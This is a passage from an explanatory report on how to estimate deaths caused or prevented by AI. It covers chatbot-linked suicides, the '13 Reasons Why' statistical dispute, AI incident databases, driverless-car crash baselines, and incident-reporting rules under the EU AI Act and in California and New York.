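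Suicides have fallen slightly since then, from 49,476 in 2022 to 48,824 in 2024 and 48,789 in 2025, while chatbots spread. But the 988 crisis line opened nationwide in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and had received more than 19 million calls, texts and chats by October 2025. KFF suggests that the line, better access to care and distance from the pandemic may all have contributed to the decline. KFF also notes that some suicides may be missing from the totals because officials recorded them as accidental overdoses.

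Annual US suicide totals can still provide evidence against a very large effect. If using chatbots for emotional support doubled a person's risk, it would add about 4,900 deaths a year, or 10 percent of all US suicides. A rise of that size would be hard to miss unless something else lowered the total by as much at the same time. An increase or decrease of a few hundred deaths would be too small to detect in the totals.

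### Lives saved

Chatbots themselves could lower the total. A person who can't afford a therapist, or can't face telling a friend, may get through a bad night by writing to a chatbot. If chatbots caused 300 deaths a year and prevented 300, the national total would not change. But 300 families would have grounds to sue, the 300 survivors would not know they should be counted, and incident databases would record only the deaths.

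Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI prevents, but their estimate counts only bad replies. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) examines why people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems turn to chatbots, and how they describe the support they get. Such accounts can show that people feel helped, but not how many would otherwise have died.

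Parikh and colleagues point out that AI could be helpful at moderate doses and harmful at extreme ones. The average effect over all users could then be close to zero, or even beneficial, while the heaviest users were dying at higher rates. A net toll should therefore be reported with separate figures for heavy users and for teenagers.

### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

Researchers have already tried to detect this kind of effect in national suicide totals. On March 31, 2017, Netflix released the first season of "13 Reasons Why", a drama about a teenage girl's suicide. *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) used monthly US deaths from 2013 onward to forecast how many people aged 10 to 17 would have died by suicide without the series. Between April and December 2017, there were 195 more deaths than forecast,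 with an interval from 168 to 222. Homicides, which the series should not have affected, did not show a similar increase.

The interval is much too narrow. The figure of 195 is the difference between roughly 1,350 deaths that occurred and 1,150 in the forecast, but the interval is about as wide as chance would produce if 195 were a count of deaths. Chance variation in the deaths that occurred gives a margin of about 72 either way, so the interval should run from about 120 to 270 at the least, before allowing for error in the forecast.

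The whole excess would disappear if the forecast baseline were 17 percent higher. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, argued that the forecast was far too flat. Suicide among young people had been rising since 2008, and the rate for males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20 percent between 2016 and 2017. That 20 percent rise can't settle whether the forecast was too flat, because it would include any deaths that the series caused.

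Romer's stronger objection was about timing. After removing the long-term trend, he found the same rise among boys in April 2017 as Bridge and colleagues had, but an equally large one in March, when the series had been out for a day at most. He found no rise over the three months after the release. Bridge and colleagues had expected girls to be more affected, since the main character is a girl, but only boys showed a clear increase. For girls, Romer found a small rise in April that could have been chance, and suggested that harm to some viewers and help to others might have partly cancelled out.

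Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that their models did include the trend, and that Romer's did not account for seasonal variation. They said that Netflix's trailers, which ran throughout March, could explain the early rise, that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that a separate team had found an increase among both sexes up to age 19. Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* that no researcher on suicide contagion would expect a trailer to have as much effect as the show.

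Romer later used the argument about seasons against the original finding. He re-examined weekly deaths for 2013–2018, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal Changes in Adolescent Suicide Explain Controversial ‘13 Reasons Why’ Findings* reports that the apparent effect disappeared once he accounted for the school year, which adolescent suicides follow, normally rising from March to April. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024), some of whom had found the increase in both sexes, responded in a letter to the journal.

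The series may have caused some deaths, but 195 is not a usable estimate of how many. The rise began before the series was released and appeared in an unexpected group, so it more likely came from the baseline. Even so, this evidence was comparatively good for its field. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* found only two studies of suicide deaths with a moderate or lower risk of bias, and both were about this series.

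National totals can reveal a large, sudden effect. Bridge and colleagues cite a study that found 1,841 more suicides than expected in the five months after the actor Robin Williams died, a rise of about 10 percent. Chance would account for a difference of only about 270 in either direction.

Chatbots are a harder case than the series, which at least had a release date and a young audience. Chatbot use spread gradually, so no single month separates the period before chatbots from the period after. The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026).

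### Studies that could find an effect

A staggered safety update would supply the missing date. In October 2025 OpenAI said an improved model had cut the rate of undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 percent. OpenAI has since added systems that use context from earlier conversations to recognize danger. If a company gave such an update to a randomly chosen half of its users some months before the rest, researchers could compare deaths in the two halves. Apart from the update, the halves would differ only by chance, so the trend and seasonal changes in deaths would not bias the comparison.

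The comparison would have to focus on people already at risk, and the company would have to identify them before the update, using the same rule in both halves. If the 230,000 Americans who show explicit signs had the invented risk of 20 times the ordinary rate, about 330 people would die in each half over a year, and chance alone could make the halves differ by about 50 deaths. Such a trial could detect a 15 percent difference in deaths but would miss a 5 percent one. The company would also have to withhold a protection it believes works from half of them, which is easier to defend for a few weeks of gradual release than for a year.

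Suicide attempts are more common than suicides, so a smaller effect would be detectable in data on attempts. *CDC's Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* counts 833,335 visits in the United States from 2021 to 2025, about 167,000 a year and more than three times the number of suicides. But a chatbot update could reduce attempts without reducing deaths by the same proportion.

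Linked cohorts, in which researchers ask people about their chatbot use and then follow them through medical and death records, would include people who never use chatbots, unlike company logs. Among 100,000 adults, about 14 die by suicide in a year, and only about 7 of them would be chatbot users, so a cohort would need millions of people or an outcome much more common than death. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would record chatbot use among adolescents without depression for a year and count new cases of depression.

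Distress that precedes chatbot use can also bias cohort studies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. Heavy users would then die by suicide more often even if chatbots had no effect on suicide risk. Measuring people's mental health before they start using chatbots would reduce this bias but not remove it.

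Coroners and medical examiners investigate suicides individually and sometimes have access to the person's phone. If they recorded chatbot use the same way in every case, researchers would no longer have to rely on the cases that families took to the press. Researchers would still need a comparison group, such as people of the same age and sex who died in accidents. Suppose that 40 percent of those who died by suicide had used a chatbot in their last month, compared with 30 percent of the comparison group. The odds of chatbot use would be about 1.6 times as high in the suicide group, but distress could explain the whole difference.

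A sharper comparison would include only people who had talked to a chatbot about suicide. Researchers would match those who died with survivors who had similar conversations, and raters who did not know the outcomes would judge the chatbot's replies. If harmful replies were much more common among those who died, distress alone would be a less likely explanation for the deaths. Coroners could identify the deaths, but only the companies have the survivors' conversations.

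## AI incident databases and reporting laws: what they can count

Incident databases list chatbot suicides mainly because families sued and reporters covered the lawsuits. A death from power station pollution or a refused treatment rarely leads to a news story that mentions AI, so it rarely enters a database. Governments have begun to require companies to report serious AI incidents, but the new laws in the European Union, California and New York also depend on someone recognizing a particular event.

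### How two databases collect events

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had recorded 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 from 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles. Just 123 named contributors sent 84 percent of the submissions. Most of these contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some search for cases. Human editors then decide whether a submission describes an incident, which the database defines as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system.

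The monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, is automated. A news platform supplies groups of articles about the same event, and a language model labels each group an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or unrelated. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may count a death twice if newspapers cover the death in May and the lawsuit in November. This helps explain why so many of its chatbot entries were duplicates.

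Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that a harm must meet to appear in an AI incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize that AI played a part, and a record must survive. Someone must then report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If each condition excluded half of the remaining cases, one in 64 would appear.

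A fatal driverless car crash usually meets all six conditions for inclusion. A heart attack caused by additional fine-particle pollution fails the first, because it looks like any other heart attack. When a patient dies after an insurer refuses treatment, the family may never learn that software recommended the refusal. Harms to poor people and to people outside English-speaking countries are also less likely to be included. The share of harms included varies so much that researchers can't estimate the total by multiplying the number of entries by a single factor.

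Because the AI Incident Database accepts academic articles, its editors could add studies that estimate deaths. But a study attributing 650 deaths to data centers would probably become one entry, just as a single crash would, so the number of entries would still not measure the number of deaths.

A rising count is also hard to interpret, because wider use of AI alone could produce it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, writes that wider use has led to a surge in harmful incidents and suggests that current prevention efforts may be falling short. But if twice as many people use a system and twice as many come to harm, the system is no more dangerous than before. Santoro (2026) adds in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that reports could double because people became better at detecting or reporting harm.

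### A test on driverless cars

California's mandatory reports on driverless cars can be used to check a news-based database. Companies that test the cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on driverless cars.

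The two series barely moved together. The database recorded up to four incidents a month and the state up to 22 collisions. The correlation between them was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so one series statistically accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Allowing two months for news to appear raised the correlation only to 0.199, and it was not statistically significant at any delay up to six months. The paper reports a comparison of 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

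The researchers also sorted every month in each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" when incidents were rising. The phases agreed in 13 of 85 months (15.3 percent), compared with about 8 (9.7 percent) expected by chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months and the state had at least one collision in every month. In the remaining 39 months the phases agreed a third of the time, which is still a poor match.

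Part of the mismatch comes from scope. The database covers the whole country and includes cars with a human supervisor, while California counts even minor collisions by companies with a testing program there. But crashes are sudden and visible, and reporters are interested in driverless cars, so a news-based count would probably track slow harms even less well.

Between December 2020 and November 2024 the number of incidents was flat, but the number per million reported miles fell by 0.023 a month. The fall is not statistically significant, since chance would produce a trend at least that steep about 27 percent of the time if the true rate were constant. The figures don't establish that the cars became safer, though they give no sign of increased danger.

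Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the database using what they know about the technology. For example, they use its entries to pick out Waymo's first reported crash in California in 2016, the start of Cruise's driverless service there in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Because they knew this history beforehand, the exercise doesn't show that experts could have found the turning points from the entries alone. A fairer test would be to give experts the entries for an unfamiliar technology, then compare their judgments with records they had not seen.

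### Human drivers as the baseline

Crashes per mile can show whether driverless cars are improving, but not whether they cause more or fewer deaths than the cars they replace. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, therefore compares its crash rate with a counterfactual baseline, the rate for human drivers in the same places. Suppose human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles on certain streets and driverless cars had one. Over 100 million miles, the driverless cars would have 100 crashes where 400 were expected, so the excess would be −300. An incident database would list only the 100 crashes that happened, so it could not show this difference by itself.

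The comparison depends on an accurate crash rate for human drivers. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, while a driverless car records all of its crashes, so human drivers look safer than they are. The human rate also has to come from similar roads, since motorway miles are much safer than city miles. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, so a driverless trip does not always replace a human-driven one. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the result, so it is important that outsiders can check the crash reports.

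Few other uses of AI have a baseline this clear. For refused care, the baseline would be the decisions staff would have made without the software, which insurers don't routinely record.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues designed their method for harms with no equivalent of miles driven. It estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, then checks which grew faster. Each combination has a name:

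| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The method also grades the evidence in four tiers. The first and strongest is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. The second is an estimate that combines several partial sources, such as survey data and company statistics. The third is a plausible range given by experts, used when no figures support even a rough estimate. In the fourth, the analyst abstains because that range covers more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The weaker of the two estimates, for harm or for exposure, determines the confidence in the result.

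The method abstains when experts' estimates range too widely, which keeps a guess from being treated as a statistic. If experts thought that automated refusals killed between 10 and 5,000 Americans a year, it would give no number. But the limit is loose enough that a range of 100 to 5,000 would pass, although that range would be little more useful to a regulator.

A simulation then shows how easily errors in the estimates could change the category. For chatbot conversations about suicide, it gave a 59 percent chance of "mitigating," 10 percent of "escalating" and 32 percent of "unclassifiable." These chances depend on the analyst's judgment of how wrong each estimate might be.

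Comparing two periods cancels reporting biases that stay constant. If the press reports one death in 100 in both years, the ratio between the years is still right, but if coverage improves to two in 100 in the second year, harm appears to double even if the number of deaths hasn't changed. This is a serious risk for AI because journalists' interest in it has changed quickly. The method also compares only totals, so it would miss a rise followed by a fall within the same year.

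The statistical model requires every harm estimate to be greater than zero, so it can't directly represent a net death toll, which would be negative if a technology saved more people than it killed. Analysts would have to estimate deaths caused and deaths prevented separately. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports and have to be measured with surveys and company data instead. In their own examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams both proved unclassifiable.

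### What the EU's definition covers

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and in access to essential services. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, says the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

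The word "indirectly" probably covers a patient who died because software wrongly led an insurer to refuse treatment. It is much less likely to cover deaths that only statistics can reveal. *Article 73*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. For a death, suspecting a link is enough. In the invented city where a cause raised everyone's risk by 5 percent, it produced 400 of the 8,400 deaths, so each death had, on average, a 4.8 percent chance of being one of the 400. Even if that total were certain, the provider would have no particular reason to suspect a link in any one case.

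The definition also requires an incident or malfunction. A data center can draw power from a coal plant, and an office program can let a company hire fewer people, without either one malfunctioning. The law would probably not cover the resulting deaths, however good the evidence.

Providers may also never hear of the deaths. A provider must report a death within ten days of when it, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. But the company that wrote an insurer's software has little reason to learn that a patient died a year after the insurer refused coverage. For AI in medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a count of Article 73 reports would leave out deaths linked to AI diagnostic devices.

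The European Commission says the reporting duty is meant to detect risks early and build public trust. It wants the reports to be compatible with the OECD's monitor, which would make the two sources easier to compare but keep both focused on events. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 and had not issued a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The final text could define "indirectly" more broadly.

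### When EU reporting starts

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that postponed the rules determining which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

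The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so the reporting duty seems to have begun on its original date. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are not yet in force. It will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Many existing systems may stay outside the rules for longer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before December 2027 must meet the high-risk requirements only if companies substantially modify them after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

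Providers of the largest general-purpose models, including those behind popular chatbots, already have a separate reporting duty under rules that took effect in August 2025. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The duty could cover a suicide that a provider linked to a chatbot, but it too would miss deaths that nobody can identify.

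Under the amended law, the AI Office will also receive reports on certain high-risk systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities must pass their own reports to the Commission, so the Commission could in principle count them all. But Mengesha and colleagues note that nothing requires the authorities to combine or publish the reports.

### California and New York

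California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover only the few companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws are limited to catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model, and neither requires the reports to be made public.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. The law refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together, so 5,000 deaths in 5,000 different homes would not meet the threshold even if the same model contributed to all of them. Smaller harms count only in special cases, such as when the theft of a model leads to a death.

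Requiring reports only for large single events is reasonable in a law about catastrophes. A company can easily tell whether 51 people died in one event, and regulators don't have to search thousands of minor reports for a serious one. But it also means that a lack of reports under these laws is not evidence about whether AI is causing slow deaths.

A law can require small events to be counted together. An EU rule, for example, requires banks to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues used similar logic to assess ten AI incidents and found that psychological harm from chatbots qualified as severe enough to escalate only when they grouped many small cases. They wrote the criteria and chose the incidents, so their assessment illustrates the idea but doesn't prove that regulators could apply it reliably.

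### Reporting use as well as harm

Regulators could require AI companies to report how much people use their systems, as California does with miles driven by self-driving cars. Companies already log most of this, so the extra cost would be modest. The main difficulty is choosing the unit of use. Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in hospitals, and the choice can greatly change the rate. The table applies them to an invented hospital where doctors suspect that AI errors contributed to 20 deaths.

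| What the hospital counts | Number a year | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output the software produces | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| Decisions in which a clinician responded to AI advice | 100,000 | 20 |
| Patient stays involving any AI | 20,000 | 100 |

A company could make its product look a hundred times safer by choosing the first row. Regulators would have to set the unit in advance, and hospitals would have to start recording when AI advice influenced a decision, which most don't do now. Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide a high rate in one group. Even a perfectly measured rate would not show that AI caused the deaths, because that requires comparing these patients with similar patients treated without it.

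Companies can fairly object that publishing usage figures would reveal their sales to competitors. They could give the regulator exact numbers in confidence and publish only broad ranges. Developers are best placed to see early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them, so Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory.

### Setting the baseline first

Before the year begins, a public agency could publish the number of deaths it expects and the formula it used. Nobody could then choose a baseline after seeing the death toll it produced. This would cost little where a country already has a good death registry.

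A baseline set in advance can still be wrong. A five-year average announced in 2019, for example, would have been too high for Lithuania in 2020. The agency should publish several baselines together, with rules for when it may revise them, such as after a pandemic.

Gomez and colleagues propose a way to monitor harms with no clear start or end. Banks track their fraud losses and raise an alarm when they exceed a set level. Because some harm is always present, an AI regulator could likewise respond to an unusual rise. This would require common definitions and continuous data from several companies. Without agreed standards, each developer would in effect set its own baseline.

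False alarms are the main problem with regular monitoring. If an agency checked 20 groups a year and each check had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would have a 64 percent chance of at least one even if nothing was wrong. A stricter test would reduce that chance but miss more real harm. In the city with 8,000 expected deaths, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect an excess of about 150. Cutting the rate to 0.25 percent, to allow for the 20 checks, would raise the detectable excess to about 250.

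### Learning from complaints

Complaints can reveal a pattern that no individual complainant could see. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare the people who report harm with everyone exposed to the same system. Suppose people with kidney disease are 10 percent of an insurer's members but file 17.5 percent of the complaints about refusals. They are overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. Some of that could arise because they complain more readily. If they file at most 25 percent more complaints per harmful refusal than members in general, their risk of a harmful refusal is still at least:

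1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average

The method's statistical tests remain valid when an agency checks after every new complaint, which limits false alarms. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage refusals, it identified groups already known to be worse affected, using only a fraction of the reports. But the 25 percent limit is an assumption that complaints alone can't confirm. The method can't detect a harm that falls equally on everyone, and it fails if people don't know anything went wrong. The agency also needs to know who was exposed, which again requires data from the company.

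Reporting systems in other industries suggest collecting complaints from many sources. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed such systems in nine US industries. They present pesticides as the model for harm spread across many people, with reports coming from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centers. Such a network is expensive to run, but it can detect illness that neither the manufacturer nor the patient has connected with the product.

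Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems work well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them. Companies and employees are less willing to admit errors if a report could lead to a fine. To reassure companies, the EU states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but families could still try to use a report in court. Regulators could run a confidential system for learning alongside a public one for complaints, though this would cost more and could hide information that victims need.

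### Linked records and repeated surveys

Linking decisions to death registrations would detect more than complaints can, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm. To protect privacy, a statistics office could replace names with codes before researchers see the data, though an unusual combination of age, town and illness can still identify someone. Chatbot conversations are far more sensitive than refusals, and many users would reasonably object to a company sharing them. Companies also worry that the results could strengthen lawsuits against them.

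Surveys do not rely on company records. Asking the same questions every year would show how many people use chatbots for emotional support, lose work to automation or are refused treatment. A random sample of 10,000 adults can measure such shares to within about one percentage point, but it is far too small to measure an effect on deaths. About 100 of the 10,000 would die in a year, and that number could vary by about 20 either way by chance. A cause that raised everyone's risk of death by 5 percent would add only five deaths.

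A survey can still help estimate a death toll by measuring the share of the population exposed. Levin's formula could combine that share with a relative risk from linked records. Surveys cost much more than counting news stories, and they miss people who are homeless or too ill to answer.

### Grading rival estimates

When estimates conflict, a government can ask independent experts to grade them. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, did this in 2006 for estimates of deaths in Darfur, a region of western Sudan where war had broken out in 2003. Published death tolls ranged from tens of thousands to about 400,000, partly because they covered different periods and areas.

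The GAO worked with the National Academy of Sciences to bring together 12 experts, who assessed the data, methods and assumptions behind six estimates. They had the most confidence in the work of a Belgian research center that combined many local mortality surveys, and less in several higher estimates by individual researchers. They did not consistently rate any of the six as highly accurate. The GAO also criticized the State Department for publishing too little about how it reached its figure.

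A review like this needs no new fieldwork, so it costs little compared with a national survey. It can also separate real disagreements from differences in definition, such as whether a toll is gross or net. But experts can share a mistaken assumption, and the choice of panel affects the result. Many of the people who know AI systems best have worked for the companies that make them.

Experts who see only published methods can't detect fabricated interviews or faulty company data. A panel grading the 2006 Iraq survey would have needed the original questionnaires to settle the main accusation against the survey. Regulators could make access to the underlying data a condition of grading, and require the panel to publish its criteria before it sees any results.

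A panel would be useful now for data center pollution, because several teams have published estimates using different methods. Nobody has published a death toll for refused care based on real decisions, so a panel on that subject would have no estimates to grade.
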